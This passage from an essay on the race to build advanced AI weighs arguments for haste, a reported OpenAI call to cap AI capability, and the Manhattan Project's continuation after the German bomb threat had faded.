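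Häggström answers the case for haste partly by questioning the people who make it. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes the transition to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Häggström thought Amodei treated pushing ahead as the only option, and feared that Amodei's ambition would make him receptive to Bostrom's calculations. Amodei's call for a slowdown several months later counts against that prediction, although Anthropic is still building more powerful systems. Häggström's worry that policymakers might take a simplified model literally is more convincing, because a government that already wants to win can quote "swift to harbor" and ignore the rest.

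Not everyone in the industry now treats superintelligence as inevitable. The Chinese news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humanity lose control over its own future. OpenAI also proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Nobody has yet explained how to measure such a limit, and no law requires OpenAI to keep to it.

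### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The American atomic bomb project is the best-known case of scientists hurrying to build a dangerous technology because they feared something worse. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The scientists' fear was reasonable given what they knew.

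But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb, just as the American effort was expanding. For more than two years, the Manhattan Project raced to beat Germany to a weapon that Germany had largely stopped pursuing. Allied investigators found strong evidence of this in captured papers at Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory around the end of that year because he had joined only to prevent a German monopoly, but almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

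They had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, and many officials hoped the bomb would end it. Rotblat recalled that his colleagues most often cited scientific curiosity, while some feared for their careers. A new deadline also replaced the old one. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted the result of the first test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, therefore pressed for the test to go ahead on 16 July, despite thunderstorms that could have dropped radioactive fallout on nearby towns.

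Building the bomb quickly did not give the United States a lasting lead either. Spies passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. Following the Americans had made the Soviet scientists' work easier, much as ChinaTalk says following the leader does for Chinese AI developers now.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because one government controlled the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it, whereas several companies in at least two countries are developing advanced AI. This makes AI development harder to stop, even when the original reason for hurrying has gone. Developers who hurry because they fear a rival should therefore check regularly how close the rival is, and decide in advance what evidence would make them slow down. The scientists at Los Alamos had made no such plan, and when the evidence from Strasbourg arrived, they were only eight months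 from a working bomb.
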